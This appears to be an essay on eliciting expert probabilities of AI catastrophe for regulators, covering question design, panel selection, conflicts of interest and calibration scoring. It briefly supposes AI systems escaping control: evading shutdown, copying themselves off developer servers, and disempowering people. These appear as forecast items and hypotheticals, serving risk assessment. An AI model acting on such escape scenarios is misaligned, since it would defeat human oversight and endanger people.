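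The new threshold is probably still too low to be treated as equivalent to a million deaths. It equates one death with $100,000, far less than governments usually assume when they weigh the cost of safety rules. The published scale also has no rule on whether losses must come from one event or may add up over the five years. Five years of reported American cybercrime losses at the 2025 rate would pass $100 billion, so an expert who thought AI was behind most cybercrime could call a catastrophe nearly certain while expecting losses only to continue at that rate.

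This makes the percentages hard to interpret. An expert thinking of money and another thinking of deaths can give very different answers about the same risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Some of the difference surely comes from who answered, but the definitions differ so much that the two sets of numbers hardly conflict. An AI assessment would do better to ask about deaths and money separately, and about several death tolls. An expert's probability shouldn't rise as the death toll in the question rises, so the person leading the elicitation can easily check whether the answers are consistent.

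### How far ahead to ask

A probability of catastrophe means very little without a time horizon. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year, for example, would amount to about 5 per cent over five years and 53 per cent over 75. The risk from AI is unlikely to be constant, so nobody can calculate the probability for one horizon from the probability for another, and the experts need to estimate each one separately.

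Saeri and colleagues chose five years as a compromise. They feared that a three-year horizon would keep the experts focused on what AI can already do, and that 10 to 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment uses a shorter horizon for emerging risks. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), it leaves out those more than two years away, as well as any risk less likely than once in 100,000 years.

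They propose supplementing assessments that rank risks by likelihood and impact by identifying capabilities that would help across many scenarios, such as the legal power to shut down a data centre. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people spread without symptoms. That is a good reason not to plan around the single most likely scenario. They prefer to leave the scenarios unweighted, though they accept that a government could weight them by probability. A government may have good reason to do so, because it can't afford every capability and will have to choose between them.

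The horizon should depend on the decision the forecast will inform. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release needs a forecast for the next few years. A licensing law might take two or three years to pass and longer to enforce, so a two-year forecast would end before the law could have any effect.

### Questions that assume a policy

A conditional question asks for the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else is true. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 is 2 per cent under present law and 0.5 per cent under a strict licensing law. One thinks that the licensing law has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and the other thinks 80. Asked for the overall probability, they should give:

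- 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.7%
- 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%

The two experts agree completely about AI and disagree about politics, but anyone who saw only their totals would think one was twice as worried about the technology as the other. For the same reason, comparing a forecast that assumes present policy with one that assumes new regulation can't show that the risk has fallen.

The assumed policy has to be specific. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short because a figure such as a share of national income might have swayed the experts without meaning much to them. They concede that different experts may have imagined different policies. That variation is acceptable in a study that ranks risks, but a regulator with a particular law in mind should describe that law.

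Asking about risk under a possible future law can also produce misleading answers, because governments are most likely to pass strict laws after a serious accident. An expert asked for the chance of catastrophe "if the United States licenses AI developers" may picture a world where AI has already proved dangerous. The expert may then give a higher probability than under present law, even while believing that licensing reduces the risk. The question should therefore state that the law takes effect on a given date and that no accident prompted it.

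Conditions can also concern technology. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, predicted the pace of AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions.

Publishing an estimate may also change the policy it was based on. If a panel reports a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe under present law and a government responds with a new law, the estimate no longer applies, and the absence of a catastrophe would not show that it was too high. Even a clairvoyant might struggle to say what would have happened under the old law. The panel can deal with this only by recording which laws it assumed, treating the forecast as void once they change, and preparing a second forecast for the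 most likely alternative.

### One question or a chain of smaller ones

The EPA task force describes two ways of asking whether a chemical will raise mortality by 10 per cent. Analysts can ask experts that question directly, or they can decompose it, asking exposure specialists how much of the chemical enters the body and health scientists what that dose does. Decomposition is attractive for AI because few people know about both machine learning and, say, the response to epidemics. But the task force cites Morgan and Henrion's finding that evidence is mixed on whether decomposition improves judgements. It also warns that experts may reject the model used to break up the question.

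A simple chain for one kind of AI catastrophe has three steps, with made-up numbers:

1. The chance that by 2035 someone builds an AI system able to carry out long projects without human help, including evading attempts to shut it down, is 0.6.
2. If so, the chance that people lose control of such a system by 2040 is 0.05.
3. If both happen, the chance that the result is at least 1 million deaths by the end of 2040 is 0.2.

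Multiplying them gives 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent. A more optimistic expert who halves each number gets 0.3 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.00075, or 0.075 per cent, which is an eighth of the original figure. Yet few people could confidently defend 0.05 against 0.025. AI experts and successful forecasters differed about eightfold on extinction in the 2022 tournament, and a gap of that size could arise without a deep disagreement about any one step.

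*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a quantitative method for tracing pathways from an AI system's features to harm in society. Where data are scarce, it recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. These reflect the uncertainty better than decimal figures do, though 0.6 and 0.075 per cent would still fall on either side of a boundary at 0.1 per cent.

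The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. For example, terrorists could use an AI system that is under perfect human control to make a pathogen, or the necessary capability could arrive in 2036. If all the other routes together have a probability of 0.4 per cent and don't overlap with the chain, the total is 1 per cent. A chain's result is therefore a minimum for the overall risk, provided that its numbers are right, and presenting it as the total would mislead people. Adding more chains could instead overstate the risk by counting the same event twice. In the Delphi study, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn that their 24 probabilities don't show how likely at least one catastrophe is.

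Dependence between the steps is easier to miss. Suppose an expert thinks today's safety methods are equally likely to prove weak or strong. If they are weak, the chance of losing control is 0.09 and the chance that this kills a million people is 0.3. If they are strong, the figures are 0.01 and 0.1. The averages are 0.05 and 0.2, as in the chain above. But a loss of control would be good evidence that the methods were weak. Allowing for that raises the last number from 0.2 to 0.28 and the result from 0.6 to 0.84 per cent. Experts are especially likely to miss this dependence if a different specialist answers each question, because the person judging the last step may not think about what the earlier ones imply.

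For these reasons it seems best to ask for both the chain and the overall probability. If an expert's direct estimate is 3 per cent but their chain comes to 0.6 per cent, they should be able to name the other routes that account for the remaining 2.4 percentage points. If they cannot, they need to revise one of the numbers.

### A sample question set

The questions below use the same causal rule and committee as the rewritten question. The short-horizon ones cover events that could happen soon, partly to test the experts' skill.

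| Outcome | End of | Policy assumed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, without permission, and runs there for a week | 2027, 2028 | None |
| One cyberattack, carried out mostly by AI agents, does at least $10 billion of damage | 2028, 2030 | None |
| At least 1 million deaths within a year | 2030, 2040, 2060 | Present law; a specified licensing law |
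| At least a tenth of the world's population dies within five years | 2030, 2040, 2060 | Present law; a specified licensing law |
| Each of the three steps in the chain | 2035 for the capability, 2040 for the rest | Present law |
| At least 1 million deaths by any other route | 2040 | Present law |

The table omits permanent disempowerment, although the AI Impacts surveys treat it as comparable to extinction. Nobody could establish by 2040 that a loss of power was permanent. The question could instead be whether people had been unable for ten years to shut down or replace an AI system that controlled a national government, but some experts will feel that this leaves out most of what worries them.

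The regulator should choose the thresholds, because how many deaths make a catastrophe is a question of values. The experts can help only by pointing out when a definition is unclear. The regulator should also keep the list of questions short. The two questions about mass deaths already require 12 probabilities from each expert, each with reasons. If time runs out, the regulator should probably drop the 2060 horizon, because the experts have the least evidence about it and few decisions in the next several years would depend on the answer.

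## Who should sit on the panel, and which conflicts of interest must they disclose?

Answering questions about AI catastrophe takes knowledge of machine learning, weapons, epidemics and government, and hardly anyone knows all four subjects. A regulator therefore needs a panel. Many of the people qualified to sit on it earn their living from AI or from work on its dangers.

### Who does what

The NRC staff give everyone in an elicitation a defined role. Proponent experts are leading specialists who make the judgements. Each gives an estimate, explains the assumptions behind it and defends it against the others. They may change their estimates, but they take no part in combining the results. Resource experts supply data or technical knowledge. One might explain how a company tested a model and where the tests are unreliable, without saying what the results imply about the risk.

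Technical integrators run the elicitation. They help choose the experts, question all of them and combine their judgements into one distribution. A lead integrator settles disputes and has to defend the final result, and the NRC staff consider this role the most important. Independent reviewers follow the work throughout. Observers from the sponsoring agency may attend the workshops but not join the discussion. If they think somebody has misread the data, they tell the project team.

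One person can hold two roles, though the NRC staff warn that people find it hard to argue for a view and then return to judging every view impartially. In a field as divided as AI, it would be safer never to let a proponent expert act as an integrator.

The same selection criteria apply to every role. Members must have the relevant knowledge, be able to evaluate other people's views impartially, accept the procedure and its training in bias, be willing to be named, and be as free of conflicts of interest as practical. Some of the best-known people in the AI debate would struggle to be impartial.

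### Why the panel has to be small

The NRC staff suggest four to six proponent experts. They found that in larger groups, contributions get lost and experts fall back on rules of thumb. If each expert questions every other expert for ten minutes, six experts need five hours but twenty need 63 hours, and the staff advise against workshops longer than three days.

Most elicitations have been about this size. The EPA task force cites an informal survey of 38 of them, in which nearly 60 per cent used six to eight experts and the largest used 24. It also cites theoretical work by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler on how little an extra expert adds when experts tend to make the same mistakes. In the simplest case, where all the experts are equally precise and the errors of any two have the same correlation, ρ, *n* experts are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5,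 six experts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and sixty are worth just under two. AI researchers read the same papers and use the same few models, so their errors could well be this closely correlated.

The formula only addresses precision. A small panel can still leave out a whole school of thought, and the EPA task force accepts that it may take more experts to find the centre of a scientific community's opinion. It suggests surveying the wider community before or after the elicitation and comparing the results. An AI panel could compare its results with the large surveys of AI researchers. If the panel's median were several times higher than the surveys' median, the integrators would have to explain why.

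### Six fields and six seats

A panel on AI catastrophe needs machine learning researchers to judge how capable and how controllable AI systems will be. Security specialists know how people steal or misuse AI systems, and biosecurity specialists know the obstacles to turning a pathogen design into an epidemic. Social scientists study how governments and companies behave under pressure. Risk analysts can combine these experts' judgements, and forecasters have experience estimating the probability of events outside their own speciality.

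Filling the six seats with one person from each field would leave only one expert per field. The NRC staff had a milder version of this problem in their project on leaks between reactor systems, which involved several specialities. The experts could skip questions outside their competence but rarely did, and afterwards they rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5. The project team and its reviewer did not think this worked very well and listed it as a possible source of bias. The NRC staff concluded that it would be better to find experts who are comfortable with all the areas, or else to narrow the problem.

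Experts of that kind hardly exist for AI, but narrowing the problem works for the component questions, which can go to separate small panels. For the overall probability, a reasonable panel might have two machine learning researchers who disagree about whether people can keep control of advanced AI, and one member each from security, biosecurity, social science and forecasting. The risk analyst would be more useful as an integrator than as a panel member. Leaving out forecasters would probably raise the estimate, since they were much less worried than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

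### Who is willing to take part

People who specialise in catastrophic risk may have chosen the subject because they already thought the risk was high. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in AI whether they agreed that catastrophic risks from it are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, but safety researchers averaged 1.57. The sample included at most ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the size of the gap is unreliable, although its direction is unsurprising.

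The survey also shows why choosing panellists by expertise doesn't solve the problem. About 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn them. If the second explanation is right, a panel of people who know the safety literature would be too worried. But a panel chosen by publications in machine learning might include people who have never thought much about the question.

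Refusals can distort the panel further. Someone who thinks there is no basis for estimating the probability of extinction has a good reason to decline. Suppose half of the suitable candidates put the risk at 10 per cent and half at 0.1 per cent, for an average of about 5 per cent. If 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second accept the invitation, the average among those who accept is 7.3 per cent. The project team should therefore publish how many people it invited and the reasons people gave for declining.

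The EPA task force describes several ways of finding candidates. For a study of deaths from fine particles, the organisers counted publications to decide whom to ask for nominations. They later added nominations from a non-profit research institute because the first method found too few toxicologists and clinical researchers. An AI project could similarly take nominations from machine learning societies, security agencies and critics of the exercise.

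The organisers could also pick two people with high estimates, two with middling estimates and two with low ones, but this largely fixes the average in advance. If only one researcher in twenty gives a high estimate, two seats out of six greatly overrepresent that view. A panel like this is good for hearing all the arguments, but the integrators would need evidence of how common each view is before they combined the estimates.

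### What counts as a conflict in AI

An employee of an AI developer may lean towards either a low or a high estimate. They may own shares worth many years' salary, which could lose much of their value if a high estimate led to strict licensing. But an established company might gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and some employees join a developer because they think AI is dangerous and want to make it safer.

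Academics can depend on developers too, through grants, consultancy or free computing credits. Other researchers depend on philanthropies that exist partly to reduce catastrophic risk. If such a researcher concluded that the risk was negligible, the funder might reasonably stop paying for the work. People who campaign for a pause in AI development, or against regulation, would find some answers awkward, as would anyone who has already publicly estimated the risk. Field mentions one researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent and another who considers it practically zero, and either would be embarrassed to move to 5 per cent.

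### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

The NRC staff say that a project should not elicit judgements from employees of companies the NRC regulates, or from people who receive substantive support from those companies, unless their knowledge is unique. They also quote earlier advice that a professional viewpoint can be a conflict of interest if neither data nor reason could change it.

EFSA (2025) applies much more detailed rules to its scientific panels. Nobody who works for the food industry or holds shares in an affected company can be a member, whatever the panel's subject. Other jobs, consultancies and advisory posts outside public institutions disqualify an expert if they overlap with the panel's work, and the disqualification lasts until two years after the role ends. EFSA's 2024 independence policy extends the ban on industry employees to employees of non-governmental organisations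 and lobby groups. The authority publishes every declaration of interests, checks a random sample twice a year and may ask to see tax returns.

EFSA has reason to be strict, because a campaign group and a journalist found direct or indirect industry links for almost 60 per cent of its experts (Food Safety Magazine, *Watchdog Group Blasts EFSA for Experts' Conflicts of Interest*, 2013). Its strict rules do not seem to have left it short of candidates. Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA Appoints 180 New Experts to Scientific Panels for 5-Year Term* reports 40 per cent more candidates for the 2024–2029 term than in 2017, though nobody knows how many more would have applied under looser rules.

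The US National Academies, which write reports for the government, distinguish conflicts of interest from bias. Their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) defines a conflict as a current interest, usually financial, that could impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. If the Academies consider a conflict unavoidable, they can appoint the person and disclose the conflict. They ordinarily treat strong opinions as a bias and balance them with other members' opinions. However, they exclude people who seem unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

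This approach depends on candid disclosure. In 2017, the Academies announced a revision of the policy after revelations that committee members had not disclosed relationships with industry (Taylor, *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*). The watchdog group POGO (2021) still wanted the Academies to publish more and to justify every exception.

The European Union already has such rules for AI. Its AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise on enforcement and warn of systemic risks, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration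 of interests. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reports that an earlier draft required members to have no conflicts of interest, and that the Commission narrowed this to independence from AI providers.

| | EFSA | National Academies, 2003 | European Commission, AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job in an affected company | Excluded | Excluded if the work could directly affect the company, unless unavoidable and disclosed | Excluded |
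| Shares | Excluded | Same test as for jobs | Declared; no express ban |
| Former job | Excluded for two years | Not a conflict | No express ban |
| Private research money | Excluded above 25% of the relevant research budget | Can be a conflict | Contracts with providers excluded if they could affect independence |
| Published opinions | No ban, but limits on reviewing one's own work | Bias, to be balanced | No specific rule |

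Disclosure is the easiest rule to follow, and the UN's scientific panel on AI requires it, but it doesn't show readers how much a conflict affected the result. Recusal, in which a member leaves the room for one item, suits a committee with many separate items to consider. EFSA uses it when a panel reviews a member's own study as part of a larger body of evidence. Recusal would work for an AI panel's component questions, but a member with shares in a developer can't be recused from only part of a single overall probability estimate.

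Copying EFSA's rules would exclude many of the people who study AI catastrophe. A research institute that depends on philanthropic money is not a public institution under those rules, so its staff could not join a panel on their own subject. Professors would also be excluded if their university receives half its budget or less from public bodies.

An AI panel would also have to adapt the 25 per cent limit on private research money by counting computing credits at their market price. Otherwise, developers could support members' research without reaching the limit. Suppose a professor has €200,000 for research on AI risk, €40,000 of it from companies. That is 20 per cent, which EFSA would accept. If a developer also provides computing credits worth €50,000, the private share rises to €90,000 out of €250,000, or 36 per cent.

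A mixture of the three sets of rules would probably suit AI best:

| Interest | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Job at a developer, or shares in one, now or within two years | No probabilities; may be a resource expert |
| Grants and credits from developers | Same rule if they exceed 25% of the relevant research budget |
| Funding from a philanthropy with a position on AI risk | Disclose; no more than two members with the same main funder |
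| Paid advocacy on AI policy | Exclude while it lasts |
| Past public estimates | Disclose and balance |

Companies could fairly complain that this treats philanthropic money more leniently than theirs. The best defence is that excluding everyone with philanthropic funding could leave too few people who have studied the subject. Limiting how many panel members share a funder at least reduces the chance that they all have the same bias.

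### Company staff as resource experts

Developers know things about their models that no outsider does, including unpublished test results. Having their staff serve as resource experts would give the panel this evidence without giving the companies a say in its probability estimate. EFSA's "hearing experts" have a similar role. They may present information and answer questions, but may not draft, vote or take part in the panel's discussion. They publish a declaration of interests, but EFSA does not screen it.

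A company can choose what to show the panel. Its employee might accurately describe nine reassuring tests and leave out a worrying tenth. The panel can reduce this risk by asking for specific records before it sees any results, and by having the company state in writing that it has withheld nothing relevant. Legal powers to obtain information would help more. On the EU's panel, the member leading a task can seek information from a provider of general-purpose AI if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, then decides whether the request goes ahead.

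Secrecy is harder to deal with. Under the EU rules, only the members working on the task see what the company supplies, whereas the NRC staff want every expert to have all the evidence. An AI panel would need all its proponent experts and reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements, and readers would still have to trust their account of evidence they could not see. Company evidence can also arrive late. In the NRC's project on reactor leaks, important design information came only about a week before the first interviews. The plant's approval process for releasing such information can take two weeks or longer.

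The panel would also lose the judgement of some very well-informed people. That seems acceptable if they can explain what they know, because the proponent experts can then take it into account. But much of an engineer's sense of whether a model is safe may be hard to put into a presentation. If an employee's knowledge is unique, the NRC's exception would allow the panel to elicit that person's estimate. The integrators could publish that estimate separately and show the combined result with and without it.

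### A standing panel or a new one each time

A standing panel saves the time it takes to recruit and train new experts, builds up a record of short-term forecasts, and makes changes in its estimates easier to interpret. If a member who puts the risk at 1 per cent leaves a panel of six and is replaced by someone who puts it at 20 per cent, the average rises by more than three percentage points without any new evidence. Replacing all six members could easily hide a real change in the risk or create a false one.

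Members of a standing panel may become attached to estimates they have already published. They may also acquire new conflicts of interest, since serving on the panel could lead developers to seek them out as consultants or employees. Appointing a new panel for each study brings in people with no earlier estimates to defend.

The EU's panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, but the Commission may give each task to a lead member and two contributors. An AI catastrophe assessment could make a similar compromise by keeping a standing pool of perhaps 40 people and drawing six proponent experts from it. Replacing two of the six each year would bring in new views. The departing members could answer the questions once more alongside their successors, to show how much of any change in the answers came from the new membership. The EU's panel must include one to three people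 from each member country, provided that suitable candidates apply. The AI pool would need a different basis for selection, because nationality is a poor guide to whether someone thinks AI will escape human control.

### When US advisory committee law applies

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers most groups of outsiders that a US agency sets up or uses to get advice. It generally requires these groups to have a charter, a balanced membership and public meetings. The EPA task force states in one chapter that the Act does not apply if a contractor establishes, controls and manages the elicitation and its experts. In a later chapter it says only that using a contractor in this way "may prevent" the Act from applying.

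The cautious version is safer to follow. An agency that chose the experts itself and paid a contractor to send the invitations could hardly claim that the contractor was in control. A standing panel that an agency appoints and regularly consults looks even more like an ordinary advisory committee. For AI, it may be better to accept that the Act applies, because critics would demand balance and openness anyway, and an agency can close the parts of a meeting that deal with trade secrets.

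A committee of the National Academies comes under a separate section of the Act. The agency can use its advice only if no federal official managed or controlled the committee. The National Academies must also publish the members' names and short biographies and let the public comment on them.

The Paperwork Reduction Act also generally requires an agency to submit a formal request to the White House budget office if it surveys more than nine outsiders. The EPA task force reports that the office has indicated the act covers elicitations. An agency could therefore consult six proponent experts without a request, but it would generally need one for its own survey of several hundred researchers to check whether those six were representative.

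## Can calibration questions test experts on an event that has never happened?

Someone can know a great deal about AI, have no stake in the answer and still be bad at expressing uncertainty in numbers. Calibration questions can reveal this before anyone relies on that person's estimates. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke looked at 33 elicitations from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, even though the questions came from their own fields.

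There is little reason to expect AI experts to do better, but they are harder to test. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the calibration questions have to be about something else, and the regulator needs reason to think that skill at those questions carries over to estimating catastrophe risk.

### Calibration and information

The best-known way of scoring experts is the classical model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. For each calibration question, an expert gives three numbers, known as the 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles. An expert asked to predict how many AI incidents a database will record next year might give 40, 90 and 250. This expert sees a 5 per cent chance of fewer than 40 incidents, a 50 per cent chance of fewer than 90, and a 95 per cent chance of fewer than 250.

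The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to a long series of questions will fall into the bands in about those proportions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch as

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the stated probability of a band, *s* is the share of true answers that fell into it, and the sum runs over the four bands. The sum, called the divergence, is zero when the shares match exactly. For a calibrated expert and independent questions, the whole quantity roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value from that distribution: the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least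 this much mismatch by chance. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and four of the true answers fall outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges, two on each side. The other six split evenly around the median. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the calculation is:

- Divergence: 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.311
- With 10 questions: 2 × 10 × 0.311 = 6.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.10
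- With 20 questions in the same proportions: 2 × 20 × 0.311 = 12.4, which gives about 0.006

This expert misses four times as often as a calibrated expert would, but with only ten questions the score is still above the usual 5 per cent cut-off for statistical significance. On a test that counted only misses, the expert would fall below it, because a calibrated expert has a 1.3 per cent chance of missing four or more questions in ten. Cooke's score also depends on where the true answers fall within the expert's ranges, and its chi-square approximation is rough for so few questions.

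An expert can be well calibrated and still not much use if their ranges are too wide to be informative. Cooke therefore also scores information, which is how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. The flat distribution covers all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, with a margin of 10 per cent on each side. For one question, the information score is Σ *p* ln(*p* / *r*), where *r* is the share of the scale that a band takes up.

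An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score. Two hypothetical experts, Anna and Ben, are on a panel where every question uses a scale from 0 to 100. Anna always answers 40, 50 and 60, and misses as often as the expert above. Ben always answers 20, 50 and 80, and misses two times in ten, once below 20 and once above 80.

| | Information | Calibration, 10 questions | Weight | Calibration, 20 questions | Weight |
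|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.15 | 0.10 | 38% | 0.006 | 5% |
| Ben | 0.23 | 0.83 | 62% | 0.62 | 95% |

Neither performed any differently in the longer test, but Anna lost nearly all her influence. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so calibration mostly determines the weights. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

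Cooke also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and he chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score. Some cut-off is needed to ensure that experts can get their best expected score, over a long series of questions, only by stating what they really believe. But it can leave very few experts with any weight. In 12 of the 33 studies, the optimised combination had exactly the same scores as the best single expert, which suggests that one person had all the weight. That would be hard to reconcile with the NRC's principle that a result should represent the whole technical community, especially for AI, where experts are so divided.

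### Whether good scores last

Performance weights are useful only if they work on questions that were not used to set them. Regulators rarely learn the answers to their own questions, so *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) divided each study's calibration questions into two groups. One group was used to set the weights, and the other to compare the weighted combination with a simple average of the experts' judgements.

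Performance weighting beat the simple average in 32 of the 33 studies when tested on the same questions that had set the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest, it did better in 26. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that result would be about 0.1 per cent. Its combined score also fell from 3.4 times the simple average's to 1.4 times. With 40 older studies added, and results averaged over every way of dividing the questions, performance weighting did better in 54 of 73 studies.

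The remaining advantage came from narrower distributions. On new questions, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the simple averages, but their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate of a failure rate, but a regulator worried about the extreme end of the distribution might well prefer the simple average, which is wider and better calibrated.

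Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, first raised the question of how performance weighting does on new data. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40.

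Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and it lands heads five times and tails five times. The two experts deserve equal weight. But removing one of the tails makes the first expert seem to have done better, so that expert gains weight just before the method has to predict a tail. The reverse happens when one of the heads is removed. The objection is sound, and it explains at least some of the difference between the results.

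Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, offered a comparison without this problem. He split the questions in each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more. For 20 or more it is about 0.005, which is still small.

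*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes a different complaint, that Cooke judged his method by the formula that had produced the weights. It also objects to his using the same questions to set the weights and to judge the method, a problem that cross-validation has since dealt with. An earlier cross-validation of 62 studies provides some independent evidence on the choice of formula. The true answer was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the simple average's median in 74 per cent of predictions.

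Clemen also asked whether the method rewards honesty on each separate question. Cooke replied with two imaginary weather forecasters, who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 per cent of the days given a 5 per cent probability, and so on. The second uses the same probabilities, but it never rains on days given less than 50 per cent and always rains on the others. A standard score that adds up the results day by day ranks the second forecaster higher, though Cooke regards that forecaster as wildly inaccurate. A farmer would probably prefer the second one too, because those forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones. But a regulator who compares a probability with a legal threshold needs events given a 5 per cent probability to happen about 5 per cent of the time, and for that purpose Cooke's emphasis on calibration seems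 right.

Overall, the evidence favours scoring experts on questions like those in the 33 studies, which covered topics such as volcanoes, invasive fish and air traffic control. None of it shows that someone who predicts ordinary quantities well can also predict an unprecedented disaster.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on that comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Its 169 entrants, a little over half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or pandemics, answered questions alone and then in teams, over four stages, and could win prizes for persuasive written reasons. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

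| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The organisers could not pay people in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which entrants also predict the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and score well if they come close. Entrants who were good at this tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among AI experts overall.

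Reciprocal scoring rewards knowing what other people think, so this result doesn't show that the lower estimates are better. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. Hadshar accepts that this could explain their scores. A panel shouldn't use reciprocal scoring as a substitute for calibration questions.

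Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This makes the dispute harder to settle with calibration questions, because short-term questions can do little to distinguish between people who give similar answers.

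By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether forecasters' short-term accuracy was related to their estimates of long-term risk. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

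With only 38 questions, on subjects as different as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed. The AI questions by themselves look more favourable to the experts:

| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
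| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the experts did worse on green technology, where progress was slower than expected. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes, against 0.32 million for the superforecasters and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to advance quickly, and were closer on AI because it was the one field that did.

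The superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress were too low, but it does not follow that their estimates of catastrophe were too low as well. After the tournament, 78 of them estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI could fully replace human labour, or change the world as profoundly, by 2070. Their median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent. The experts' median without that assumption was 2 per cent. So most of these superforecasters would have remained less worried than the typical expert even if they had been convinced that powerful AI was coming. The two groups disagree largely about what would happen after it arrived, and the four results provide very little evidence about that.

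The institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This should worry a regulator, because a test full of such questions rewards people who habitually expect nothing unusual, and that habit would lead someone to miss a catastrophe.

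### How many questions a rare event needs

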